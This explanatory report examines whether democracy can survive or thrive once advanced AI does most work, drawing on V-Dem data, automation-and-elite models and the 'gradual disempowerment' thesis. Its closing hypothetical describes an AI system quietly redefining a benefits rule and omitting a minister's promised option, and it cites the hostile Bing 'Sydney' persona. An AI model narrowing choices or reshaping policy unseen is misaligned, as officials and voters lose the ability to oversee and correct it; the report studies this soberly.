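# Can democracy thrive, or only survive, in a world transformed by advanced AI?

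## What it means for a democracy to survive or to thrive

Democracy is a form of government in which the people decide who rules them and, to some extent, how. In modern states they do this mainly by electing representatives. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as writing, planning or weighing evidence. These systems have improved so quickly in the 2020s that political scientists, economists and AI researchers now debate what would happen to democracy if machines did most of the work, and much of the thinking, that people do today.

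Part of the disagreement over whether democracy will survive is about what "survive" means. Someone who expects it to survive may mean only that elections will continue, while someone who thinks it is dying may mean that elections no longer give ordinary people much say. Both can be right about the same country, so it helps to distinguish a low standard for survival from a higher one for thriving.

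### Survival

The low standard goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who in 1942 described democracy as nothing more than a system in which competitive elections select the rulers. The philosopher Karl Popper valued the same arrangement because it lets citizens get rid of a government without bloodshed. The political scientist Adam Przeworski defends this minimal account against richer definitions in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*. He complains that democracy has become "an altar on which everyone hangs his or her favorite ex voto" (a worshipper's offering at a shrine). According to the host of the podcast In Pursuit of Development, Przeworski's later book *Crises of Democracy* defines democracy as a system in which incumbents lose elections and leave when they do.

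According to LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014), which covers around 3,000 elections since 1788, a country's first change of government through the ballot box is rare. Incumbents seldom lose, and those who do often refuse to leave office. After a country's first such change, incumbents become much more likely to lose and to accept defeat. Part of this pattern may arise because countries that manage a first change already differ from those that don't, rather than because they get used to transferring power.

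The test is whether those in office *can* lose, which is difficult to know until they do. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts Botswana as a democracy for more than 50 years, yet a single party governed the country for nearly six decades before it lost the 2024 election and left office peacefully. Someone who required a defeat as proof could not have judged Botswana a democracy until then.

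Critics call the minimal account too thin, but it requires competitive elections, which rules out a ruler who jails every rival and then counts the votes honestly. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, Przeworski quotes the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq, who argue that real competition also requires civil and political rights, neutral election administration and predictable law. He concludes that the minimal account requires more than it seems to. Researchers can still disagree about particular countries when they apply it, and they have classified Russia and Venezuela differently.

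From here on, a democracy *survives* if competitive elections continue and those in office can lose them and leave.

### Thriving

In *On Democracy*, Robert Dahl (1998) arrived at a higher standard by asking what rules an association would need if its members agreed that they were all equally qualified to take part in its decisions. He proposed five criteria, which a block of flats run jointly by its owners can illustrate.

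The first, effective participation, requires that all members have an equal and effective chance to make their views known to the others before a decision. An owners' association that meets only on weekday mornings fails this test, because people with day jobs never get to speak. The second, voting equality, requires that everyone can vote and that every vote counts the same, so an association that gives the penthouse owner five votes and the other owners one vote each fails it.

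The third criterion, enlightened understanding, means that members have a fair chance, within reasonable time limits, to learn about the options and their likely consequences. A board that hands out a ninety-page roofing contract at the door and calls the vote ten minutes later denies them that chance. Dahl included this criterion because the claim that people are equally qualified to decide holds only if they have had the opportunity to inform themselves.

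A group could satisfy all three criteria and still be a sham democracy. Dahl imagines a constitution that lets members discuss and vote only on matters put forward by an executive committee, whose seats are open only to the largest property holders. His fourth criterion is therefore control of the agenda, which means that the members themselves decide what comes up for decision. Owners in a building lack this control if they vote every year on the colour of the stairwell but can never vote on whether to dismiss the managing agent. The fifth criterion is the inclusion of all, or nearly all, adults who live permanently under the rules. The building fails this criterion if tenants who have lived there for twenty years have no vote. Dahl notes that most advocates of democracy rejected this last criterion before the twentieth century.

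Dahl offered the five criteria as a standard to measure against, and warned that they sometimes conflict. No state has ever met them in full, and he thought it unlikely that any would, so thriving is a matter of degree.

The criteria also leave out whether a decision can be carried out. If the owners vote unanimously for a new boiler, but the association has no money and no plumber will come, they have followed a good procedure and will still have no heat. Citizens are in the same position when their government cannot collect taxes, staff its hospitals or make a powerful company obey the law. So from here on, a democracy *thrives* if citizens have real, informed and roughly equal influence over what government does, and government can carry out what they decide.

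### A country that survives without thriving

Averland, an imaginary country, has clean elections. Every adult can vote, each vote counts once, and the governing party has lost three of the last five elections and left office peacefully each time. Three families own all the newspapers, broadcasters and large websites. They back different parties, so the contests are close, but a citizen whose views none of the families shares cannot reach a wide audience. The finance ministry publishes the budget only as a single total, so voters choose between the parties without knowing what either spent money on. Under an old law, a council of former ministers, who appoint their own successors, decides which bills parliament may debate, and it has never allowed one on land or inheritance.

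Averland easily passes the minimal test. Nobody there has cancelled an election or stuffed a ballot box, and a foreign observer would see nothing wrong on polling day. It meets Dahl's criteria of voting equality and inclusion but fails on participation, understanding and control of the agenda.

Survival does not guarantee that a large modern democracy will thrive, but thriving almost always requires it. Citizens who cannot remove their rulers do not have final control over the agenda, whatever else they enjoy.

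### How researchers measure democracy

The most detailed figures come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 country experts, most with doctorates, contribute ratings, and the data run from 1789 to 2025.

V-Dem's electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and builds on Dahl's earlier list. It has five components: the share of adults with the right to vote, whether elections fill the top offices, how clean those elections are, how freely people can organise, and how freely they can speak and publish. As Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, V-Dem combines the components once by adding and once by multiplying, then averages the two results. In the multiplied result, high scores elsewhere cannot make up for a missing essential, because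 a single zero makes the product zero. The liberal democracy index adds ratings of legislative and judicial checks on the executive, civil liberties, and the rule of law.

Laws and public records largely settle the first two components. For the rest, V-Dem depends on experts, typically five to ten for each rating. Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* reproduces one of the questions, which is whether the expert would consider a national election free and fair, taking into account the period before the election, the day itself and the aftermath. Experts answer on a five-point scale from 0, for a fundamentally flawed election, to 4, for one with only minor and mostly unintended faults. They commonly differ from the average by almost a full point. A statistical model corrects for experts who are consistently strict or lenient, and gives less weight to those whose ratings move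 in the opposite direction from their colleagues'.

Knutsen and colleagues concede that the model cannot correct for a shift in which all the experts on a country become stricter together. Little and Meng suspect that something like this has happened. Backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by those who hold office, has been in the news so much that experts may have become quicker to see it. Little and Meng therefore looked at facts that take little judgement to record. They found that ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and that leaders evade term limits no more often than they used to. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* also finds no change, or at most a modest decline, in the average level of democracy.

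Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested this suspicion in an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts. About half answered a question on democracy worldwide before assessing the trend in their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. If pessimism about the world affects judgements of single countries, the first group should have rated their own countries lower. They did, but only slightly, averaging 0.31 against 0.35 on a scale where 0 means substantial decline, and the difference could be due to chance. Oddly, thinking about global democracy first did lower the experts' ratings of trends in local restaurants, which the researchers had included as a comparison. The result is only partly reassuring, because several of the researchers help to run V-Dem, only about a fifth of its experts took part, and changing the order of two questions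 is a weak substitute for ten years of alarming news.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different standards in mind. Little and Meng's facts are mainly about survival. The experts' ratings also cover the press, the courts and the legislature, which a thriving democracy needs. Knutsen and colleagues point out that recent backsliding has mostly happened through these institutions, and much less through crude election fraud. Governments could therefore be losing elections as often as ever while the freedoms around elections shrink. Even the liberal index covers only part of thriving, because it contains little on how well voters understand their choices and does not measure whether a government can deliver what they chose.

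### Where democracies stood at the end of 2025

The figures below, from Nord and colleagues, compare the state of democracy at the end of 2025 with earlier years. An *electoral* democracy has free and fair multiparty elections with adequate freedom of speech and association. A *liberal* democracy also has effective checks on the executive and equal protection of civil liberties.

| Measure | Earlier | End of 2025 |
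|---|---|---|
| Democracies of both kinds | 95 (2016, the peak) | 87 |
| Liberal democracies | 45 (2009, the peak) | 31 |
| Autocracies | 82 (2004, the low point) | 92 |
| Share of world population in democracies | 50% (2005) | 26% |
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 (2005) | 44 |
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 (2005) | 18 |

Some of these numbers are less certain than they look. Many countries are close to the line between democracy and autocracy, and Nord and colleagues estimate that there are plausibly between 74 and 95 democracies. One large country crossing the line can also greatly change the share of the world's population that lives in a democracy. Our World in Data reports that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India alone has 1.4 billion people.

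The choice of average matters just as much. Nord and colleagues find that the population-weighted level of liberal democracy has fallen back to where it was in 1978. If every country counts equally, it is back to its 1995 level, a tenth below its 2012 peak. In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call some of its conclusions overstated. They prefer to count countries equally, and on that basis the global average of the liberal democracy index fell from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, with no statistically significant change in 175 of 179 countries. Their objection seems fair about the single year, but they accept the longer decline, which they trace first to losses of free expression and association and more recently to coups. They see no general fall in the quality of elections in countries that still hold them.

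The United States was the main exception in 2025. Its score on the liberal index fell from 0.75 to 0.57, the largest one-year drop in American history by V-Dem's measure. Its rating for congressional checks on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, and freedom of expression also fell sharply. The ratings for elections did not change, but this does not show that elections stayed sound while other institutions decayed, as in Averland, because V-Dem mostly rates elections only in the years when they take place. The 2025 score for clean elections therefore describes the 2024 vote, and the data end before the midterm elections of November 2026.

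Democratic decline is often reversible. Roughly 70 percent of the episodes of autocratisation in the current wave have been reversed, according to Nord and colleagues, and elections were often the turning point. Mauritius was classified as an autocracy in 2023, voted out its government in 2024 and was a democracy again by 2025.

Advanced AI can account for very little of this history. Countries moving towards autocracy have outnumbered those moving towards democracy since 2012, and their number peaked at 50 in 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. Any effect AI has on democracy will be on institutions that were already under strain.

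### What advanced AI would add

By late 2026 the strongest AI systems can write and repair software, do research-level mathematics, and complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, often with little supervision. But they still fail at jobs that a competent employee would find routine. *Advanced AI* here means more capable systems that can do most economically valuable mental work at or above the level of skilled people, which many call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Superintelligence* would be far more capable than any person or institution at nearly all mental tasks. Public life already uses the weaker systems. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes AI that selects the news people read, moderates their online conversations, helps governments allocate resources, and informs the decisions of courts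 and officials.

In a world transformed by AI, AI systems would do most of the work rather than assist with it. Most of the income that governments tax would come from machines. AI could also do the daily work of ministries, police forces and armies, and citizens might get most of their knowledge of politics from it. Every democracy so far has depended on human workers and officials, so the whole record of democratic backsliding and recovery comes from such countries. That record is still the best evidence on how democracies fail, but it only partly applies to a society in which the state could manage without most of its people.

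There are four broad positions on what advanced AI would do to democracy. The bleakest is that automation will bring democracy down, because rulers who no longer need people's work or cooperation will have little reason to give up power. The second is that elections will continue but citizens will gradually lose their influence over anything that matters. The third, held by optimists, is that AI could make self-government work better than it ever has by helping citizens understand and discuss public questions and helping governments act on their conclusions. The fourth is that people would be better off if they willingly transferred authority to AI, which depends partly on whether governing oneself has any value apart from its results.

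## The view that automation will bring democracy down

In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel makes the case that automation will end democracy. His definition of democracy is roughly this report's standard for *survival*, plus a broad right to vote. He argues that democracy has been rare in history, which gives little reason to expect it to last. He also argues that industrial economies gave the powerful unusual reasons to accept democracy, and that automation would remove those reasons.

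### A short exception in a long record

States have existed for about five thousand years, and for most of that time nearly all were dictatorships. Uruk, in Mesopotamia, was probably the first, and the most common theory is that a small class of priests ruled it. Monarchy later spread across the Near East and lasted for thousands of years. A few small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of centuries, but early states with democratic features tended to lose them as they grew or fell under the influence of larger neighbours. Democracy became common only in the last two hundred years, with a severe reversal on the way. In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023), the political scientist Carles Boix counts 28 countries with competitive elections and votes for all men after the First World War, but only 13 by 1940.

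Two centuries is a short time for a social trend. Witch-hunting took off in Europe early in the sixteenth century, killed tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel admits that other trends have lasted far longer, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam. He doesn't count how many two-century trends survived and how many died out, so his examples show that democracy could recede, but not how likely that is.

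The result also depends on where the count begins. Before there were states, people lived by foraging, often in bands that made decisions together, although researchers dispute how equal those bands were. Dictatorship is fairly recent if the count includes these bands, and democracy is common if it includes only industrial states. Choosing between these counts requires a theory of what causes democracy. Garfinkel instead takes the foragers as evidence that economic change can reduce freedom, because farming led to states, social hierarchy and slavery.

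### Why elites gave way

Garfinkel takes his theory of causes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2006). *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on the origins of democracy, divides society into a small elite, usually the rich, and a much larger group of citizens. The elite sets policy in a dictatorship, while in a democracy the majority sets it and taxes the rich for the benefit of everyone else. Citizens therefore want democracy and the elite does not, so the theory has to explain why an elite that controls the state would ever share that control.

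The argument starts with the threat of revolution. Citizens without votes can still strike, riot or occupy the capital, especially during a slump or after a lost war. The elite could offer them higher wages or cheaper bread, but once the crowds go home it will have no reason to keep paying. The citizens know this, so they don't trust the offer. The right to vote is harder to withdraw than a bread subsidy, so extending it is a promise they can believe. In 1839 J. R. Stephens, a campaigner for working men's votes in Britain, called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question, a bread and cheese question". Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought in the reform bill of 1831, told Parliament that its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

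The elite can also use force, as South Africa's white government did for decades. But repression destroys property and can bring sanctions, and if it fails the elite may lose everything. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that democracy arises when citizens don't believe the elite's promises and the elite would lose more from repression than from democracy.

Industrialization changed how much the rich stood to lose from democracy and from unrest. Land is easy to tax and can be worked with forced labour, so landowners had much to fear from voters and less to fear from unrest. Factory owners can move their capital elsewhere, benefit from schools that train their workers, and lose heavily when unrest stops production. Garfinkel adds that cities made it easier for crowds to gather, and that mass armies gave ordinary men weapons and leverage, since they could refuse to serve.

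Boix's history suggests that the type of industry mattered for democracy. Early British factories replaced skilled artisans with machines and unskilled labour, and workers' share of national income fell from around 60 percent in 1800 to 45 percent by 1845. Full democracy became possible only with electricity and the assembly line, when factories needed semi-skilled workers, wages rose broadly and incomes grew more equal. If Boix is right, machines helped democracy when they made ordinary workers more valuable, and machines that replace those workers could harm it.

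### The elite's choice in numbers

Suppose a country has a total income of 100 a year, and the richest tenth of its people, the elite, earns 50. The citizens are so well organised that the elite must either repress them or give them the vote. If they get the vote, they will set a tax of 30 percent on all incomes. The elite will pay 15 of the 30 this raises. Collection will use up 5, and the government will share the other 25 equally among everyone, so the elite will get back 2.5. Democracy will therefore cost the elite 12.5 a year. Repression would cost it 20, so it gives the citizens the vote.

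Now suppose machines take over most of the work. Total income stays at 100, to keep the comparison simple, but the elite owns the machines and earns 90. The same tax would take 27 from the elite and give 2.5 back to it. Repression would cost much less, because machines would do part of the policing and strikes would no longer stop production.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
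| Elite's income before tax | 50 | 90 |
| Tax the elite would pay | 15 | 27 |
| Elite's share of the payments | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Yearly cost of democracy to the elite | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| Yearly cost of repression to the elite | 20 | 5 |
| What the elite does | Concedes | Represses |

Either change alone would have made repression worth it for the elite. If repression still cost 20, the elite would pay that to avoid losing 24.5. If the elite still earned only 50, it would pay 5 to avoid losing 12.5. So keeping incomes fairly equal wouldn't protect this country if repression became almost free, and keeping repression expensive might not protect it if inequality grew this much.

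The citizens could ask for a lower tax of 6 percent. If the same fraction were lost in collection, this would cost the elite 4.9, slightly less than repression would. Elections would be safe, but citizens would end up with about 14 units of the country's income, compared with 29.5 under the higher tax, so democracy might survive without thriving. Real countries have made similar bargains. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how the African National Congress accepted limits on majority rule to end apartheid, and how General Pinochet's constitution under-represented Chile's cities, which made its later democracy less redistributive and more stable.

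In the full theory, inequality gives citizens more reason to revolt but also gives the elite more to lose by giving way. Citizens in very equal societies have little reason to revolt, so the elite can stay in power without much force, which is how Acemoglu and Robinson explain Singapore. In moderately unequal societies, such as nineteenth-century Britain, citizens have more to gain from revolt, and the elite can still accept the losses from giving way. In extremely unequal societies, such as South Africa under apartheid, the elite has so much to lose that it fights. Automation on the scale of the example would move a country towards the South African case. If citizens could no longer threaten the elite, the elite would not need to repress them.

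### Overturning a democracy that already exists

In a country that is already democratic, the elite would first have to take power back. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) compare what a coup costs the rich with what it saves them. The turmoil destroys part of everyone's income in the year of the coup, while the elite saves on taxes for as long as it holds power. Voters could try to prevent a coup by promising low taxes, but they would have no reason to keep that promise once the danger had passed. The elite faced the same problem with its offers of bread.

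Suppose the elite in the invented country expects to rule for ten years after a coup. Before automation, it would save 125 in redistribution but spend 200 on repression, so it would lose money even if seizing power were free. After automation, it would save 245 and spend 50, so a coup would be profitable if seizing power cost less than 195, which is more than two years of the elite's income.

One protection is to spread ownership before that point. If citizens owned enough of the machines to earn 50 again, the 30 percent tax would once more cost the elite only 12.5. *A Theory of Political Transitions* recommends land and education reform for similar reasons, but warns that the prospect of reform can itself provoke a coup, as in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. Citizens could more easily spread ownership while the elite still needed their work.

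### What AI would do to the causes of democracy

Taxes are only one reason scholars have given for democracy's success. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a paper for the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Moritz von Knebel (2026) reviews three explanations for why democracies arose and three for why they have lasted. He then considers how large-scale automation would affect each.

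| Cause | How it helped democracy | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with falling inequality | Elites had less to fear from redistribution | Growth continues, but a few owners of AI receive most of the gains |
| Need for soldiers | Rulers gave the vote in return for military service | Automated weapons reduce the need for recruits |
| Need for educated workers | Employers gained from public schooling, and workers could bargain | Employers need fewer skilled people |
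| Growth and innovation | Democracies may have invented more and grown faster | AI innovates equally well under any regime |
| Success in war | Democracies had loyal troops and better weapons, and chose their wars carefully | Loyalty matters less, and autocracies may use new weapons with fewer scruples |
| Good decisions | Central planners could not process enough information | AI processes it for them |

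Von Knebel considers two routes to dictatorship most plausible. On the economic route, inequality rises, the middle class disappears, and the powerful stop tolerating elections because they need workers less. On the military route, states stop depending on large civilian armies, while surveillance and automated weapons make revolts easier to prevent or defeat.

Von Knebel's evidence is better for some of these causes than for others. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, which supports the link between soldiers and votes. The argument about schooling is weaker because, as he notes, the gains took decades to arrive and were too widely spread to matter much to any one factory owner. He admits that there is no conclusive evidence yet about AI's effect on inequality.

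The argument's weakest inferences are about why democracies have lasted. One study of 132 countries found that autocracies innovate less, but others found no difference, so democracies may have no innovation advantage for AI to remove. Democracies also win wars partly because leaders who answer to voters are careful about which wars they start, and automated weapons wouldn't change that. Von Knebel thinks better decision-making is the advantage democracies are most likely to lose, but he relies mainly on the historian Yuval Noah Harari's suggestion that AI would let autocrats use data centrally. Even with much better computers, a dictator might still be poorly informed if officials are afraid to report bad news.

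Von Knebel also doubts the main cause in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites' fear of being overthrown. He finds little relation worldwide between how heavily armed citizens are and how democratic their country is, and concludes that this fear probably did not drive the rise of democracy. Gun ownership is a poor test, because strikes and crowds can bring down a government without guns. But if he is right, easier repression matters less than the invented example suggests, and most of the danger comes from the falling need for workers and soldiers.

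### Cases the theory does not explain

Garfinkel concedes that industrialisation cannot explain why India has long been a democracy while China is still a dictatorship. Acemoglu and Robinson say their theory fits votes for women less well than votes for men. In almost every European country women got the vote later than men, as they entered the workforce and ideas about their role changed.

Garfinkel also mentions a rival theory from Ben Ansell and David Samuels, who explain democracy by conflict within the elite. They argue that newly rich people without political power support elections because they fear greedy rulers more than they fear poor voters. If that is how democracy arose, some owners of AI companies might defend it, since a dictator could seize their data centres more easily than an elected government bound by courts could. The invented country leaves out this possibility because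 its elite acts as a single decision-maker.

Evidence for the theory's prediction about inequality is mixed. In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), Daniel Treisman used records of past democracies to estimate which conditions preceded a breakdown, and high pre-tax inequality was not one of them. If anything, unequal democracies failed slightly less often, though the difference was never statistically significant. Boix, using data for 1900 to 2017, found that democracy is rarer in unequal countries and that the effect weakens as countries get richer. The two results are compatible if inequality does more to keep democracy from starting than to end it, since Treisman looked only at countries that were already democratic.

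Neither study covers a world like the one Garfinkel fears. The Gini index measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has all of it. Boix's high-income countries range from 20 to 45. In the invented country, automation raises the Gini before taxes and payments from 40 to 80, a level that only poor countries have reached.

Another difficulty is the model's assumption that a rich elite ends democracy to lower its taxes. Treisman found that elected leaders who undermined the system from within were responsible for 76 percent of the cases since 1972 in which a country lost its "free" rating from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights. Coups were responsible for 23 percent. Elected leaders may want many things besides lower taxes for the rich. Automation could still help a president who wants to ignore an election result,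 by making strikes and disobedient soldiers less of a threat.

### Whether democratic values would hold

Acemoglu and Robinson mostly leave out people's attachment to democracy for its own sake. They think it would change their conclusions only if it outweighed material interests. In the invented country, this attachment would make repression harder, for example because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, or make some of the rich unwilling to support a coup however much they stood to gain.

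Treisman found little evidence that such values have protected democracies. He reanalysed a large collection of opinion surveys from 1988 to 2017 and separated liberal democracies from weaker ones. In the weaker ones, public support for democracy tended to fall before the quality of democracy did. In liberal democracies, the estimated effect of public support was close to zero, and in Poland, Hungary and the United States, support and quality tended to move in opposite directions.

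He also re-examined a study that had linked the attitudes of Latin American political leaders to democratic breakdown. The link disappeared when he left out Argentina and Uruguay, where the armed forces had favoured dictatorship. There is almost no good data on political leaders' beliefs, so values may matter more than these results suggest. But the results give little reason to expect public opinion alone to stop a determined ruler, and the Latin American cases suggest that soldiers' beliefs may count for more. Those beliefs could matter less if soldiers' work were automated.

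### Why old democracies last

A better-supported reply is that old democracies rarely break down. In Treisman's estimates, democracies that had been democratic for longer were more likely to last, and in most versions of the estimates so were richer ones. He cites the political scientist Milan Svolik, who found that the odds of survival improve dramatically after about 20 years. According to figures on the political science site Good Authority, the estimated risk that American democracy would break down in a given year had fallen below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. The estimated risk was 78 times higher for Germany in 1932 and 203 times higher for Chile in 1972.

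Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that once a country has elections, people build parties, trade unions and other organisations that depend on them, and will fight to keep what they have built. The majority may also gain more control over the armed forces. In the invented country, these changes could push the cost of seizing power above 195.

Since Treisman made his estimates, several old democracies have deteriorated. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for more than 50 years. According to the V-Dem Institute, six of the ten countries that their latest report newly identifies as becoming more autocratic are in Europe and North America, including Italy and the United Kingdom. Treisman told the European Center for Populism Studies that he sees "many parallels" between Donald Trump's tactics and those of autocrats who rule mainly by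 controlling information. His forecast was about survival, and the United States still counts as an electoral democracy, so these changes don't refute it. But long experience of democracy has not protected the courts, legislatures and press as well as it has protected elections.

Von Knebel cites a study in which only about a fifth of democracies that began to decline avoided breakdown, while Nord and colleagues found that roughly 70 percent of recent declines were reversed. Both can be true because some countries, such as Mauritius, lose their democracy and then recover it. But this kind of recovery depends on citizens still being able to pressure the government after the breakdown.

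It is hard to say how much of this durability would outlast automation. Every old democracy in the data has had both long-established institutions and a state that needed its people's work, so the data cannot show which of the two preserved democracy. If parties, courts and the habit of accepting electoral defeat did, old democracies could remain stable after their citizens stopped working. But if those institutions were strong because workers could strike and soldiers could refuse orders, they would weaken as machines replaced workers and soldiers. Trade unions look most exposed, since employers would lose nothing from a strike by people whose work they no longer needed.

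### Whether a richer elite would mind sharing

Automation may also make everyone richer, including the elite, and an extra million means less to someone who already has a billion. Boix argues that the rich therefore resist redistribution less as their incomes grow, until fighting democracy would hurt them more than the taxes it brings. Suppose total income in the invented country rises tenfold, to 1,000, and the elite earns 900. With the same tax rate and the same fraction lost in collection, democracy would cost the elite 245 and leave it with 655, more than 17 times the 37.5 it kept after tax before automation.

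This helps only if repression puts the elite at risk of more than losing money. An elite that could pay 50 for repression or lose 245 in redistribution would save money by choosing repression, however rich it was. But a coup can end in prison or death, and people who will be very rich either way have little reason to take that risk. Boix's reply is therefore strong while repression is dangerous for those who order it, and weaker if machines make it safe. It also assumes that the elite mainly wants money, but someone who wants power for its own sake may not want it any less after becoming rich.

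Another reason Boix thinks breakdown is unlikely in developed countries is that elected governments tend to respond when many voters are losing out. They could retrain workers, slow down some uses of AI, or give everyone a grant of capital at birth. He is more worried about poorer countries, which could lose industries as robots make it cheaper to produce close to rich customers, and where fewer governments have to answer to voters. But he also warns that those who gain most from AI could become influential enough to block redistribution even as an electoral minority. In 2012 the richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 40 percent of all contributions to federal election campaigns, compared with 10 to 15 percent until the early 1990s. People with that much influence over elected politicians might be able to block redistribution without a coup.

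### Garfinkel's own doubts

Garfinkel is much less certain than the title of his essay suggests. He says he had not read much about democracy and would not be stunned if experts found parts of his argument misleading. He thinks Acemoglu and Robinson's account captures a fair part of the truth, but he also accepts Boix's point that a larger economy could make elites less afraid of sharing. Automation might protect democracy directly if machines that counted votes and enforced the law were harder to corrupt than people, though the same machines could make a dictatorship harder to remove.

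His forecast is for a thousand years from now, and it assumes that at least a million people are still alive and largely govern themselves. He first gave an 80 percent chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies than in 2021. He later lowered it to 65 percent and called the number "mostly made-up". He based the estimate mainly on how rare democracy has been in the past, with automation as a supporting reason, so it isn't the probability that AI will end democracy. Many democracies could also survive even if the share of people living in them fell.

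Garfinkel was optimistic about the nearer term, giving about a 70 percent chance that the average country would be more democratic in 2050 than in 2021, because he did not expect automation to matter politically for some time. He made an exception for very rapid progress in AI, and progress since then has been rapid. The argument about automation applies only while people are still in charge. Garfinkel thought the end of human work might soon be followed by a world so changed that the word "democracy" would be hard to apply.

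## The view that elections will continue while citizens lose influence

On this second view, democracy could lose most of its substance without anyone overthrowing it. Companies, ministries and voters would hand over more and more work to AI because AI does it well, until elections had little effect on what happens. Jackson and Woolley warn in *AI's Real Dangers For Democracy* (2025) that AI may preserve "only the facade of democracy".

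*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of the argument. The title refers to people losing influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, with no single seizure of power. This could happen even if no AI wants power and every system does exactly what its operator asked.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people have explicit controls, such as voting, striking, boycotting companies and giving money to causes. The other is that these systems cannot run without people. A tax office needs clerks who turn up and taxpayers who mostly pay without being forced, and a police force needs officers who will follow orders. This dependence is an implicit control, because an institution that treats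 people badly enough stops working. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit control matters more than voting, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

American consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and so does the consumer spending that guides what companies make. Companies that insist on human approval for every decision lose business to faster rivals. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to have soon, which makes replacement more likely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how ordinary workplaces could contribute, because teams of people and AI could outcompete people working without AI by being more efficient, even if their work reflects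 human values less well.

In the harsher outcome, machines outbid people for land and energy. In the milder one, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments while a growing share of the economy serves purposes that have little to do with them. The milder outcome may be harder for a democracy to deal with, because few voters would feel they had anything to complain about.

Culture has had a different safeguard: ideas needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined their communities tended to disappear along with those communities. AI can now write and spread ideas itself. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting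 could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, and one chatbot is weak evidence that culture as a whole will drift away from human needs.

Besides the workers and soldiers in Garfinkel's argument, states need officials to interpret the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate much of this work, partly because rival states will. They accept that citizens might get less crime, less petty corruption and better services. But politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, and citizens would find decisions harder to understand or challenge.

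### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people use one of these systems to correct another, they often move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, citizens have money again, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If the government also regulates AI-made media to protect the public, it gains influence over what voters hear about the government. Companies can use their profits to influence politics and culture at the same time, as tobacco companies did for decades.

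Kulveit returns to this reply in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, where he reports that it is especially common among people who specialise in just one of the three systems. Each of their answers is reasonable on its own, but each relies on another system staying under human control when that system is under the same pressure.

The links between the systems could also help people. Citizens with secure incomes have more time for politics, and a free press can expose a captured ministry. Kulveit and colleagues show that losses in one system can spread to others, but not that they will usually spread faster than repairs do.

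### A benefits rule over twelve years

A hypothetical case shows how citizens could lose their influence while elections continue. A country pays a housing benefit to people who cannot afford their rent "through no fault of their own". Parliament never defined the phrase, so officials interpret it case by case.

In the first year, the ministry buys an AI system that reads each application and recommends a decision. An official spends half an hour on each file before deciding. The AI makes 30 mistakes in every 1,000 cases, so officials work 500 hours to find 30 mistakes, or about 17 hours for each. Three years later, it makes only 3 mistakes in every 1,000 cases, and finding each one takes about 167 hours. Checking the AI's work seems more wasteful as the AI improves, so the ministry makes its recommendation the default. Officials can still change it, but they have to write a justification.

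The government loses the election in year four. The new minister keeps the system, because applicants now wait a day for a decision instead of ten weeks. When officials retire, she doesn't replace them.

By year six, nobody reads the refusals. The AI has been treating people who gave up a job to care for a parent as responsible for their own hardship. Parliament never voted for this, and the ministry's error rate doesn't reveal it because the ministry counts a decision as correct if it matches earlier ones. *AI Has a Democracy Problem* points out that the people who carry out a policy often create and change it as they go. Here the AI has done so, and the way it treats these carers is now what the law means in practice.

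Carers complain, and in year eight the opposition wins an election after promising to help them. The new minister asks the AI for options, and it drafts three. It leaves out the change she promised because it predicts that the change would disrupt forty other rules, and no official knows enough to check that prediction. She picks one of the three. In year twelve the country holds another election, on time and with an honest count, and most carers still get nothing.

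*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a formal model of people who follow AI advice, uses two older ideas of power to help explain what happened to the minister. In 1957, Dahl defined power as getting someone to do what they otherwise would not do. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep options from being considered. The AI had both kinds of power over the minister, although nobody had given it any authority. By Dahl's later criteria for democracy, the country's citizens still have equal votes but no longer control the agenda.

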